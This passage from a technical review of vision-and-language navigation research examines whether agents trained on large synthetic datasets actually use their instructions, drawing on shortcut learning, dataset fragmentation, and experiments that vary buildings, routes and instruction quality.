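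Sampling routes differently can raise the instruction's worth. Routes that use a fork's three exits equally raise its worth at that fork from 0.90 to 1.10 nats, and routes with more forks raise the average per step. If half of the steps were real choices instead of a fifth, the average would rise from 0.18 to 0.45 nats. A builder can also pair the same fork with a second instruction that calls for a different move, which is the idea behind counterfactual labels.

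More accurate instructions could matter more than either. In the example, replacing the random half with correct text multiplies the worth by 4.6, while equalising the exits raises it by about a fifth. Real datasets will have other proportions, and comparing next-action accuracy with and without the language gives a rough measure of them. But even an accurate instruction is worth nothing at the fork if it fits all three exits, as Marky's "Leave the room" does.

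### Why real learners depart from the ideal

The argument so far concerns ideal predictors. Real agents are finite networks trained step by step on a limited set of examples, and each of these differences can make them use the text more or less than an ideal predictor would.

**Optimisation.** A network may fail to learn something useful because it learns something easier first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small case. The correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, so a network cannot determine it from either input alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in almost every example. They trained a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, which makes small corrections after each batch, using fresh examples each time. The network learned the shortcut exponentially fast,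 and this then suppressed learning of the true rule. It ended up right on nearly all the examples where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly all the others, even with enough data to learn the rule if there had been no shortcut.

The proof applies only when exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of examples contradicts the shortcut, the network eventually learns the rule too, though it does not forget the shortcut. A fork where the usual exit is wrong 40% of the time is closer to this fixed-share case. If the usual exit is wrong only once in a thousand routes, the fork is closer to the case in the proof, and more data might do little within any practical length of training.

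Earlier research on networks with several kinds of input had suggested the same. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) found across several tasks that such networks tend to rely on one input and neglect the other, and attributed this to differences in how fast they learn from each. *Modality Competition* (2022) analysed why joint training on several inputs can do worse than training on the best one alone. For robot arms, *APT* (2026) argues that an action module starting from random weights is biased towards using only vision, because that solution is simpler and has almost the same loss.

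**Model capacity.** Mutual information measures everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but most readers cannot use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines usable information as the drop in loss that a given family of models can achieve with the input. For an agent that cannot recognise a wicker chair, "turn at the wicker chair" has little usable information, however accurate it is. Pretraining on images and text can make the same sentence usable without any change to the navigation data. So a better model can strengthen the incentive to use language even when a larger dataset of the same kind does not.

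**Finite samples.** The most important qualification for the debate about scale comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model a learner as choosing the solution with the lowest value of

(cost of the model) + N × (excess loss per example),

where N is the number of examples. A simple shortcut has a low fixed cost but loses a little on each example. Learning the real rule costs more at the start and pays off only once N is large enough. More data of exactly the same kind can then move a learner from the shortcut to the rule, even though the mutual information has not changed.

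In the hall, the agent switches to using instructions when N times the worth of an instruction exceeds the extra information needed to learn to use it. If that amount is 90,000 nats, a figure chosen only for illustration, an agent with correct instructions needs about 100,000 forks, or 500,000 steps at one fork per five steps. With half of the instructions random, it needs about 460,000 forks, or 2.3 million steps. On this account, scale can compensate for poor instructions, but in this example it takes about 4.6 times as much data.

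Marty and colleagues tested the idea on a network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and with more images the network moved from colour to shape. In other runs, the images carried watermarks with patterns specific to each image's source, which were highly predictive but took many examples to learn. The network relied on shape at medium dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

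The watermarks resemble knowledge of particular buildings. An agent trained on many routes through a few houses may eventually memorise the houses. Using a larger number of distinct watermarks delayed the switch away from shape, which suggests adding buildings as well as routes to a dataset. The comparison is loose because the theory treats the clues as separate, while a navigation agent can combine habits, landmarks and words in one decision.

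A lower log loss does not necessarily mean better navigation. Serikbayev and colleagues state that their derivation is not a theorem about optimisation, finite models or navigation success, and they tested how far it helps in practice. They made 136 small training sets for a simulated four-legged robot, each containing example routes generated by a different program, called a demonstrator. For each set, they measured how often the demonstrator changed its first decision when only the goal changed. With two balanced goals and a demonstrator that always turns left or right, this rate equals the mutual information in bits.

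The rate had a rank correlation of 0.467 with how often the trained models made the correct choice for both goals. But adding it to a prediction that already used the demonstrator's accuracy did not clearly improve the prediction. Using the prediction to pick the 16 most promising of 80 held-out sets gave an average model score of 0.811 with the rate and 0.838 without it.

One likely reason is that mutual information does not measure whether instructions are correct. A generator that always swapped left and right would produce text with as much information about the moves as a perfect one, but an agent trained on that text would turn the wrong way when following human instructions. Even a correct first command did not guarantee arrival. In 768 simulated episodes, the first command was correct 637 times, but the robot reached the target only 503 times.

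### Diversity within datasets and fragmentation between them

Large training sets often combine several smaller ones, which can create a new shortcut. Xing, Luo and colleagues studied this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), using Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from separate datasets. They told three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets. All three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another.

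The researchers examined 27 of the component datasets. The images within each dataset were far less varied than those in common image collections, and most datasets had fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset, and only 3.70% of dataset pairs shared any task. A model that recognises the dataset from the background or camera angle can therefore rule out most tasks before it uses the instruction.

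Their mathematical account starts with two equally large datasets that have no camera angles and no target objects in common. Within each, angle and object vary independently. In the merged set they are linked, because the angle identifies the dataset and the dataset narrows down the object. As a share of the total variety, the strength of this link is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of angle and object within the two datasets, in bits. With one angle and one object in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle determines the object completely. With four equally common angles and four objects in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The absolute mutual information is one bit in both cases. Variety within each dataset makes the shortcut less sufficient, but the angle still identifies the dataset.

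Overlap between the datasets can break the link, and Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on it that falls to zero when the overlap is complete. The bound does not hold in general. For example, suppose both datasets contain the same two angles and the same two objects, but the first uses angle 1 and object 1 90% of the time each, and the second only 10%. The overlap is complete, yet angle and object still have 0.32 bits of mutual information in the merged set. To break the link, the datasets also need to use the shared elements in similar proportions.

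The experiments support the general idea. In LIBERO, the researchers built pairs of datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, then tested the models on the opposite combinations. When the datasets were more varied or closer together, models that had relied completely on the shortcut generally began to have some success. One exception was a model without language input, which did not improve with more object positions. The wrong kind of variety also made results worse. Raising the number of camera angles from 2 to 10, with a separate angle for each task, reduced one model's success on the opposite combinations to zero.

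They also fine-tuned π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed by a different camera. People watched the test videos and scored each attempt from 0 for no shortcut to 1 for a clear one.

| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
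| Plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

In a separate test, the researchers edited images to swap objects between scenes. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The real-arm tests used only ten trials per condition. The version with a third object had more demonstrations than the original, and the researchers did not test adding the same number of ordinary demonstrations, so quantity may have contributed. Quantity is unlikely to explain most of the effect, since more footage with each object tied to its own camera would have strengthened the misleading link.

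### Merging navigation datasets

Navigation researchers face a similar problem when they merge building collections. Suppose 90% of routes at one kind of fork go left in one collection and 90% go right in the other. The merged set looks balanced, and the instruction appears to provide 0.69 nats of information about which way to turn. But if the agent can tell the collections apart, for example because one uses photographs and the other rendered images, it can apply the habit that fits each. The instruction then provides only 0.33 nats, as it did in each collection alone. Counting left and right turns over the whole dataset would not reveal this.

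Xing and colleagues conclude that adding data fragmented in the same way can worsen generalisation. They advise varying the important factors within each dataset, making them overlap between datasets, and holding fixed what is hard to vary. For navigation, that would mean sampling the same mixture of short, long, direct and indirect routes in every collection, and using the same instruction styles throughout. ScaleVLN comes fairly close, with one sampling rule and one type of generator for both HM3D and Gibson. Adding Marky-Gibson would bring in longer routes with detours, but only in Gibson buildings, so an agent could learn to predict detours from a building's appearance.

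## Experiments that vary the number of environments and trajectories

To compare the effect of adding buildings with that of adding routes, researchers have to vary the number of each separately. Few experiments do this, and most of those that do score the agent mainly by how often it succeeds in unseen buildings.

### Gibson buildings and new viewpoints

Kamath and colleagues compared several pretraining sets for their agent, MARVAL, before fine-tuning it on human instructions. The starting set in the table below contained R2R, RxR, the Speaker-Follower pairs and about a million Marky instructions, all in the Matterport3D training buildings. The scores are percentages in unseen buildings.

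| Added to the starting set | RxR SR | RxR nDTW | R2R SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0 | 56.9 | 40.3 |
| Synthesised viewpoints | 50.9 | 61.6 | 52.2 |
| Gibson buildings | 55.6 | 64.4 | 52.5 |
| Gibson and viewpoints | 55.9 | 65.1 | 54.2 |
| Gibson, viewpoints and a larger model | 58.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Adding Gibson raised success by 10.6 points on RxR and 12.2 points on R2R. Gibson introduced both new buildings and new routes, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

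The starting set also probably makes the gain look larger than it is, because it includes error-prone Speaker-Follower instructions. Without them, the agent reached 50.2% on RxR and 50.0% on R2R with no new buildings. Removing them from the largest configuration, which included Gibson, added only 1.1 points on RxR and 1.8 on R2R. About half of the RxR gain and most of the R2R gain could therefore come from diluting the bad instructions.

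The synthesised viewpoints added 11.9 points on R2R without changing the routes or instructions, so the agent had probably been relying on exactly how the training panoramas looked. When the training set already included Gibson, they added only 0.3 points on RxR and 1.7 on R2R, presumably because the new buildings already supplied new views. The larger model added another 2.4 points on RxR and 1.4 on R2R.

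After fine-tuning, MARVAL's advantage over earlier agents was much larger in familiar buildings than in new ones. The previous best system on RxR was an ensemble of three agents trained with EnvEdit, which alters the appearance of training images. The difference is even clearer in success rate than in nDTW. In seen buildings, MARVAL succeeded 75.9% of the time and the ensemble 67.2%, but in the unseen test buildings the rates were 60.7% and 60.4%. Marky's million Matterport3D instructions describe the seen buildings, so MARVAL had plenty of opportunity to learn their layouts.

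Kamath and colleagues also generated Marky instructions for the test buildings and trained the agent on them. Its success rate in those buildings rose to 61.8%. So familiarity with a building helps, but synthetic instructions alone gave the agent only a little familiarity.

### Separating buildings from routes

In the ScaleVLN experiments, Wang and colleagues independently varied the number of buildings and the number of instruction-trajectory pairs. They used DUET, an agent that builds a map of the positions it has seen and can return to any of them. They pretrained every version on R2R, PREVALENT and some portion of the HM3D data, then fine-tuned it on R2R alone.

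| HM3D buildings | HM3D pairs | SR, seen buildings | SR, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| 200 | 700,000 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| 400 | 700,000 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| 800 | 700,000 | 83.4 | 76.3 |
| 800 | 1.4 million | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| 800 | 2.89 million | 79.2 | 76.6 |

With 700,000 pairs, increasing the number of buildings from 200 to 800 raised success in unseen buildings by 1.4 points. With 800 buildings, doubling the pairs lowered success slightly, and quadrupling them raised it by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of buildings matters more than the number of pairs.

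The differences are small, however. On R2R's unseen validation set of 2,349 instructions, 0.3 points amounts to eight episodes, and a score near 76% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from sampling alone. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues report how much scores vary between training runs. Scores rise at each step from 200 to 800 buildings, as expected, but the gain isn't much larger than the noise. The 3.7-point gain from adding all of the HM3D data is more reliable. The 0.6-point gain from repairing HM3D's rendered images is too small to interpret, while the 1.8-point gain from repairing Gibson's is more likely to be real.

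Miao, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller grid in *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation*. They trained NaVILA, a vision-language-action model for navigation, on artist-designed interiors and tested it on requests that imply a destination, such as getting water from a table. With 60,000 training pairs, success rose from 23% with 100 scenes to 27% with 200, 31% with 400 and 36% with 800. With 800 scenes, success rose from 36% with 60,000 pairs to 40% with 120,000 and 42% with 240,000. Across the grid, doubling the scenes added 4 to 6 percentage points, and doubling the pairs added 2 to 4.

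More pairs clearly helped in this experiment, although they barely helped with ScaleVLN. The most likely reason is that Miao and colleagues had fewer pairs per scene, between 75 and 300 at 800 scenes, while ScaleVLN had between about 875 and 3,600 per building. An agent probably learns less from each new route through a building when it has already trained on many others there.

The pattern also holds for a much stronger model. *LightNav-0* (Light Origins Team, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on more than 2,000 scenes and tested it on the benchmarks with free movement. Using all of the data instead of an eighth raised success by 13.2 points on R2R-CE and 12.3 on RxR-CE, while using all of the environments instead of an eighth raised it by 16.7 and 21.1 points. Leaving out an environment probably also removed its routes, in which case the variety of environments accounts for roughly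 the difference between these gains, 3.5 points on R2R-CE and 8.8 on RxR-CE.

The gains from more data had shrunk by the last doubling, which raised scores by 0.8 points on R2R-CE and 1.4 on RxR-CE. A model twice as large did slightly worse on both.

The kind of route can also matter more than the number of routes. *Lifting Unlabeled Internet-level Data for 3D Scene Understanding* (2026) compared navigation data built from internet videos with a larger set of about 20,000 trajectories from YouTube. The smaller set gave higher success and SPL, which the paper attributes to better-structured trajectories.

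### The gap between seen and unseen buildings

ScaleVLN's fine-tuning results are its most direct evidence on memorisation. Fine-tuning on R2R alone gave success rates of 79.2% in seen buildings and 76.6% in unseen ones. Keeping the HM3D data in the mix raised these to 80.0% and 79.1%. Adding PREVALENT as well lowered the unseen score to 77.1%, so more data from buildings the agent already knows can hurt performance in new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to overfitting to the 61 Matterport3D training buildings.

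The gap can shrink without any improvement if the seen score falls. In the table above, quadrupling the pairs cut the gap from 7.1 points to 2.7, almost entirely because success in seen buildings dropped from 83.4% to 79.2%. Another version, pretrained on R2R and HM3D without PREVALENT, had no gap, with 75.0% success in both kinds of building, but it did worse in both than the best version.

The effect holds for more than one agent. In the appendix to the ScaleVLN paper, Wang, Li and colleagues trained three others, including Seq2Seq, the type of network that Anderson and colleagues used in 2017. The table compares training on R2R and PREVALENT with training that adds ScaleVLN or, for Seq2Seq and EnvDrop, replaces PREVALENT with it.

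| Agent | Seen, without ScaleVLN | Unseen, without ScaleVLN | Seen, with ScaleVLN | Unseen, with ScaleVLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 58.2 | 37.3 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| EnvDrop | 66.1 | 59.2 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| HAMT | 74.9 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 70.5 |

Seq2Seq's score fell by 8.3 points in the buildings it had trained in and rose by 10.2 in new ones, narrowing the gap between them from 20.8 points to 2.3. This is what one would expect if the model relied less on knowledge of particular houses and more on something general. These results are good evidence that large, varied datasets reduce memorisation.

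The performance gap between seen and unseen houses doesn't measure reliance on exploration priors, since Krantz and colleagues' agent without instructions also had almost no gap. A dataset would close the gap whether it taught the agent to use the instructions or replaced its knowledge of particular houses with better general habits.

Adding more buildings also does not by itself close the gap between seen and unseen buildings. When Wang and colleagues trained DUET with the 800 HM3D buildings and AutoVLN's navigation graphs, success rose from 76.9% to 84.4% in seen buildings but did not improve in unseen ones. With ScaleVLN's own graphs, success in seen buildings rose only to 79.8%.

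AutoVLN's sparser graphs presumably yielded fewer routes. Having fewer routes might explain the high seen score, since ScaleVLN's smaller samples also did best in seen buildings. But it doesn't explain the lack of improvement in unseen buildings, because 700,000 pairs on good graphs were enough to reach 76.3% there. The blocked links remain the likelier cause.

### Searching for the goal and stopping there

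The original DUET scored 69% on R2R's test split, where people score 86%. DUET reached 77% with the ScaleVLN data, and 80% when Wang and colleagues also gave it a larger image encoder and altered the training images with EnvEdit.

An agent could reach such a score partly by searching. It could ignore the directions, wander until its view matches the destination described at the end of the instruction, and then stop.

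Searching makes paths longer, and the agents walk further than R2R's average reference route of 10 metres. The two ScaleVLN agents averaged 12.4 and 14.1 metres in the unseen validation buildings, and about 14 metres on the test split. But people averaged 11.9 metres on the test split, so some of the extra distance is normal in an unfamiliar building.

The excess distance also doesn't seem to come from the synthetic data. The original DUET walked 14.7 metres on the test split. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the version without HM3D averaged 13.5 metres in unseen buildings, and the version with all of it averaged 12.8. DUET can go back to any position on its map, which makes searching easy. MARVAL has no such map and chooses only among neighbouring positions. After training on 4.2 million pairs, it averaged 10.2 metres on the test split, with 62% success.

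Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of successful episodes, where 1 means the shortest possible path. On the test split, this is about 0.88 for both the 80% agent and people, and about 0.86 for the original DUET.

Even with an average of 0.88, search followed by recognition could account for a sizeable minority of successes. If the agent followed the shortest path in three-quarters of its successful episodes, it would have walked about twice the necessary distance in the rest. The averages do not suggest that this kind of search became more common as the data grew.

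The difference between oracle success and success measures how often an agent gets near the goal but fails to stop there. On the test split, this difference was 7 points for the original DUET (76% against 69%), 6 points for the 80% agent (86% against 80%) and 4 points for people. With the new data and the other changes, the agent got near the goal more often but became only slightly better at stopping there. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent's success rate is still 6 points below that of people, about the same as its difference between oracle success and success, and suggest working on stopping next.

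*Image2Sim* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a larger experiment. They turned captured and synthetic images and videos of 19,936 scenes into navigable environments and generated more than 10 million training samples. They started with the human-annotated R2R and RxR data, then increased the number of generated samples and scenes together. On R2R-CE, success rose from 46.1% to 56.9%, 63.8% and 66.3%. Oracle success rose from 53.8% to 72.9%, so the gap between oracle success and success narrowed from 7.7 points to 6.6. SPL divided by success rate rose from 0.90 to 0.93.

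The researchers describe the gains as log-linear and unsaturated, though the last increase was the smallest. The numbers of scenes and samples increased together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

More searching therefore explains little of the improvement from scale. When agents trained on the larger datasets reached the goal, they mostly took reasonably direct paths. They could have done so by following the instructions or by guessing better where the route goes. Path length can't be used to distinguish the two on R2R, because every reference route is a shortest path.

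### Longer and less direct routes

The strongest evidence for scale is that success also rose on benchmarks with longer or indirect routes, which are better suited to that question.

In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, adding Gibson data raised nDTW on RxR from 56.9% to 64.4%, although Ku and colleagues had designed RxR to make guessing hard. The paper does not discuss how closely successful episodes matched the path, but dividing its SDTW figures by the success rates gives an average match of 0.87 before Gibson was added and 0.88 after. If the additional successes had come from taking shortcuts to the goal, this average should have fallen. The argument is not conclusive, because more than half of RxR's routes are shortest paths and the new successes may be mostly on those routes.

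R4R, a benchmark made by joining pairs of R2R routes end to end, removes much of that doubt because an agent that heads straight for the final goal will usually miss a large part of the route. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned HAMT on R4R after pretraining it with and without ScaleVLN. With the extra data, success in unseen buildings rose from 41.5% to 44.2%, nDTW from 51.2% to 52.8% and SDTW from 30.0% to 32.7%. The average path match among successes rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74. These gains are modest and come from a single comparison, but they are hard to attribute to a habit of taking the shortest path.

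The same data helped on tasks with other kinds of language. On CVDN, where the agent must interpret a dialogue, Wang and colleagues report that their agent moved an average of 6.97 metres closer to the goal on the test split, compared with 5.58 metres for the best earlier system. The systems also differ in design, so the data may not account for all of the improvement.

*ScaleNav* (2026) tested a real four-legged robot on twelve tasks in an exhibition hall, a lounge and an office, with five trials per task. The robot succeeded in 39 of 60 trials without pretraining on internet videos and in 50 of 60 with it. Success rose in all three places, but the evidence is limited because there were only twelve tasks and repeated trials of the same task are not independent.

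Recent systems trained on large datasets differ in how closely they follow the described route. On RxR-CE, the Image2Sim agent of Wang and colleagues succeeds in 65.1% of episodes with an nDTW of 70.5%. *LightNav-0* succeeds in more episodes (73.6%) but has a lower nDTW (67.4%). Its nDTW is also below the 70.0% of DualVLN, an earlier system that succeeds in 61.4% of episodes.

LightNav-0's success rate was 12 points higher than DualVLN's, but it kept less closely to the routes its instructions describe. This happened even though its training includes a bonus for matching the reference path, which its developers added to discourage the agent from reaching the goal while ignoring the instruction. The three systems differ in too many ways to conclude that the data caused the weaker match.

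## Experiments that vary the quality of generated instructions

Each synthetic building adds images, routes and instructions at once, so a higher success rate does not show that an agent learned anything from the instructions. Researchers can test whether it did by keeping the routes and changing the instructions. If agents do equally well after training on bad instructions, most of the benefit of scale must come from something other than language.

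In one study, pretraining agents on nonsense instructions did little harm, while in others, better instructions brought large gains. Much of this difference comes from whether the agents then trained on human instructions before the test.

### Pretraining on nonsense

Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, damaged the pretraining text of two agents, HAMT and VLN-BERT. HAMT, which picks one move at a time, started from random weights and was pretrained on R2R's human instructions plus about a million generated ones from PREVALENT. VLN-BERT, which ranks complete routes that another agent proposes, started from a model already trained on images and text, and its navigation pretraining used only the human R2R data.

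The researchers shuffled the words of each instruction, paired routes with instructions for other routes, or removed the text. They then fine-tuned every agent on R2R's human instructions and tested it in unseen buildings.

| Pretraining text | HAMT, SR | VLN-BERT, SR | HAMT, next-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.8 | 54.7 | 73.1 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1 | 55.8 | 73.8 |
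| Sentences in the wrong order | 56.3 | 54.7 | 74.9 |
| All words shuffled | 55.9 | 54.0 | – |
| From other routes, at random | 51.8 | 54.2 | 63.0 |
| From other routes, in blocks | 49.0 | 50.9 | 62.9 |
| None for half of the routes | 56.0 | 54.5 | – |
| None at all | 27.2 | 28.7 | 63.4 |
| No pretraining | 45.8 | 44.3 | – |

HAMT's success rates are averages over three runs, with a standard deviation below one point. The last column shows how often HAMT predicted the next move correctly after pretraining but before fine-tuning.

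The 63.4% accuracy without text is close to a direct measurement of an exploration prior, because HAMT had never trained on an instruction and did not know the buildings. Normal instructions raised accuracy by less than ten points, to 73.1%, but the difference compounds over a whole route. If the steps were independent, an agent would get six decisions in a row right 15% of the time at 73.1% accuracy and 6% of the time at 63.4%.

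Shuffling the words within sentences did not lower HAMT's next-action accuracy, so the shuffled text still contained most of what the model could use. In the example house, a shuffled instruction would still include "stairs", "bathroom", "bed" and a single "right". "Right" could apply in only one place, so its position in the sentence hardly matters.

Instructions from other routes did more damage. HAMT predicted moves no better with them than without text, so it had learned nothing from the words about where to go. After fine-tuning, it still reached 51.8%, six points above the agent with no pretraining. Normal pretraining added twelve points, so half of the benefit depended on the text matching the route. The rest presumably came from practice with images, typical routes and ordinary English.

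The result was worse when all the instructions for a route described the same wrong route (the "blocks" in the table). A consistent false pairing may be easier to learn, and then harder to unlearn, than a random one.

Pretraining with no text was far worse than no pretraining. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to damage to the part of the network that processes language, which fine-tuning could not repair. HAMT's accuracy at filling in missing words was 4% after pretraining with no text, compared with 73% after pretraining on mismatched instructions. The two versions predicted moves equally well before fine-tuning, but were almost 25 points apart afterwards. An agent can apparently learn to use instructions during fine-tuning if it has already learned to process language.

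HAMT still reached only 25.1% when 1% of the routes, roughly 1,800, had instructions. Pretraining on R2R's 4,600 human-annotated routes alone gave 53.7%, so the many examples without instructions probably lowered the score.

### Object names with random filler

The researchers also built Unigram + Object, a generator that writes deliberately nonsensical instructions. An object detector lists the five most prominent objects at each position along a route. For every two positions, the program picks three of the ten detected objects. It then adds random words between the object names, sampled by their frequency in R2R's instructions, until the text reaches a typical length. In the example house, the output might begin "the stairs to and railing picture. you left door sink the mirror." The objects are real and appear in roughly the correct order, but any "left" or "right" is there by chance.

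VLN-BERT did about as well after pretraining on this text (54.5%) as on human instructions (54.7%). HAMT, which had no earlier language training, reached 51.0% with the larger set of routes. Mixing in fluent instructions from other, randomly chosen routes raised its score to 54.4%, slightly above the 53.7% from human R2R data alone.

Putting the object names in random order lowered HAMT's success from 51.0% to 49.0%, and replacing the detected objects with random ones lowered it to 44.3%. Next-action accuracy was 67.5% with the real objects in order and 63.6% with random ones. Real object names therefore supplied about four of the ten points of accuracy that a normal instruction adds, which fits Hahn and colleagues' finding that some agents relied only on nouns.

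### The human instructions behind every score

Zhu and colleagues conclude that for pretraining on R2R, the number of routes matters more than instruction quality. They pretrained HAMT on different parts of its data and compared the results.

| Pretraining data | SR after fine-tuning | Next-action accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human R2R data | 53.7 | 74.6 |
| Generated data, cut to the size of R2R | 53.5 | 67.3 |
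| All generated data | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| Both | 57.8 | 74.5 |

At equal size, human and generated data led to almost the same final success rate. Before fine-tuning, the agent trained on human data was seven points better at predicting the next action, but fine-tuning on human instructions removed this advantage. The full generated set, with 38 times as many routes as R2R, only matched the human data on next-action accuracy. It did better on a purely visual task, identifying hidden parts of images, where accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. The four-point gain in success rate therefore seems to come mainly from better visual learning.

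Fine-tuning also had a large effect in the ScaleVLN experiments, where Wang and colleagues tested DUET both before and after it. Directly after pretraining on R2R and PREVALENT, DUET reached 47.4%. It reached 55.1% with the HM3D data added and 57.0% with all of ScaleVLN. Fine-tuning on R2R's 14,000 instructions raised these scores to 72.9%, 76.6% and 78.1%, and reduced the benefit of adding the HM3D data from 7.7 points to 3.7. Some of the improvement must come from DAgger, which the researchers used only during fine-tuning.

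A pretrained agent seems to need only a few thousand accurate human instructions to learn most of what R2R requires. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a normally pretrained HAMT reached 55.3% success when fine-tuned on a selected 30% of R2R's instructions, compared with 57.3% when fine-tuned on all of them. Without pretraining, the same cut lowered success from 48.1% to 43.0%.

The study therefore shows that an agent can tolerate bad text early in training if good text follows, but not that it can learn to follow directions from nonsense alone. The evidence on word order is stronger because the researchers also shuffled the words in the fine-tuning text in some runs. In those runs, HAMT never trained on a grammatical instruction, yet it succeeded in 50.0% of test episodes with normal instructions.

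Damaging the pretraining text also changed which episodes the agent got right, even where it barely changed the average success rate. Two normal HAMTs that differed only in their random seed had the same result, pass or fail, on 85% to 88% of episodes. A normal HAMT agreed with one given shuffled pretraining on 75% to 79% of episodes, and with one given mismatched pretraining on 72%. Unrelated agents with these success rates would agree on about half. The researchers did not alter the instructions at test time, so the scores cannot show whether the agents with damaged pretraining relied less on the instructions.

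### Speaker against Marky

Kamath and colleagues compared the Speaker-Follower generator with Marky, scoring their agent before any separate fine-tuning. Every version in the table trained on the human instructions from both R2R and RxR, mixed with any synthetic data it used.

| Added to the human data | RxR, SR | R2R, SR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.2 | 33.5 |
| Speaker instructions | 25.0 | 41.0 |
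| Marky instructions | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Both | 45.0 | 40.3 |

On RxR, Marky's instructions raised success by 27 points and the Speaker's by about two. But the two datasets differ in size, route length and language as well as text. The Marky set has about a million instructions for 330,000 routes, while the Speaker set has 178,000 of each. Marky's routes average 9.5 steps, compared with 5.1 for the Speaker's. RxR is partly in Hindi and Telugu, and only Marky generates instructions in those languages.

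R2R is a fairer test because it is in English, its routes are about as long as the Speaker's, and the Speaker was trained on it, while Marky was trained on RxR. Marky's instructions still gave a success rate nine points higher, though the larger number of routes may explain part of the difference.

The last row is the best evidence that bad instructions do harm. Success fell on both benchmarks when the Speaker's routes and instructions were added to Marky's, and the number of routes cannot explain a drop. The drop is surprisingly large given that the Speaker's instructions made up only about a seventh of the combined set, so some of it may be variation between training runs.

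The larger drop on R2R may be due to instruction length. The Speaker's instructions average 21 words and Marky's 87, so an agent can easily tell them apart. If it learns that short instructions are often wrong, it will also discount R2R's, which average 26 words. This would explain why adding a million Marky instructions did not improve performance on R2R once the training data included the Speaker's instructions.

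### Judging generators by their text

In Wang and colleagues' ScaleVLN experiments, agents did slightly better with the EnvDrop speaker's instructions than with GPT-2's, but the difference was 18 episodes out of 2,349, too small to rank the generators. The EnvDrop speaker also scored higher on BLEU-4 (27.7 against 24.4), which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human instructions. Both generators were weak, so the experiment could not have shown how much good instructions help agents.

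BLEU is also a poor guide to whether an instruction works. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021) compared instructions from nine sources and found that neither BLEU nor three similar scores correlated with how well people could follow them. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations mentioned, agreed best with people's performance.

*FOAM* (2022), a generator that takes the agent's performance into account, has almost the same BLEU score in unseen buildings as the EnvDrop speaker (31.10 versus 31.13), but EnvDrop can leave out a step that FOAM includes. On one route, the human instruction ends at an outhouse "through the door on the right". FOAM's instruction also goes through the door on the right, while EnvDrop's stops in front of the door and so omits a step the follower needs to finish the route.

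Human ratings have a different weakness, because raters can overlook ambiguity. For *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), raters gave an average of 5.2 out of 6 to 640 instructions that a model had written and people had checked. The raters watched a video of the route and saw it on a map, so they could spot a wrong turn. But they already knew which door was meant, so they were less likely to notice that an instruction would also fit another door. *NavComposer* (2025) replaces human ratings with automatic scores for how well the text matches the route, how consistent its details are and how varied its language is. An instruction that fits several exits could score well on all three.

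Training an agent on the generated instructions is a more direct test of their quality, if the comparison keeps the amount of data equal. *VTInstructor* (2026) reports that adding 20,000 of its generated instructions to the human data raised success by 3 points on both R2R-CE and RxR-CE. That is a good gain from a small set, but the baseline had no extra data, so the gain cannot be attributed to the quality of the instructions alone.

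### How SRDF refines its instructions

Wang and colleagues began their work on SRDF by showing that a larger dataset does not always produce a better agent. They trained agents on one dataset at a time and tested them in R2R buildings the agents had not seen. Training on R2R's 14,000 human instructions gave 65.9% success and 55.9% SPL, while ScaleVLN's 4.9 million synthetic pairs gave 63.9% and 50.1%. PREVALENT's million instructions, set in the same buildings as the human ones, gave 67.1% and 54.8%.

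The agent trained on ScaleVLN reached the goal almost as often as the one trained on human data, but it took longer paths. Dividing SPL by success gives 0.78 for ScaleVLN and 0.85 for R2R. An agent that searches more and uses the directions less would produce this pattern, although the change from HM3D to Matterport3D images could also contribute.

SRDF stands for Self-Refining Data Flywheel. It alternates between improving an instruction generator and improving a navigator, without further human annotation:

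1. The researchers fine-tune Mantis, a language model that accepts several images, on R2R's human instructions. Its input interleaves the views along a route with the angle of each turn.
2. The generator writes instructions for about 3 million routes in HM3D and Matterport3D. It samples several varied versions of each for the navigator, and writes one version using the most probable words for its own later training.
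3. A DUET navigator pretrains on the varied instructions and fine-tunes on R2R.
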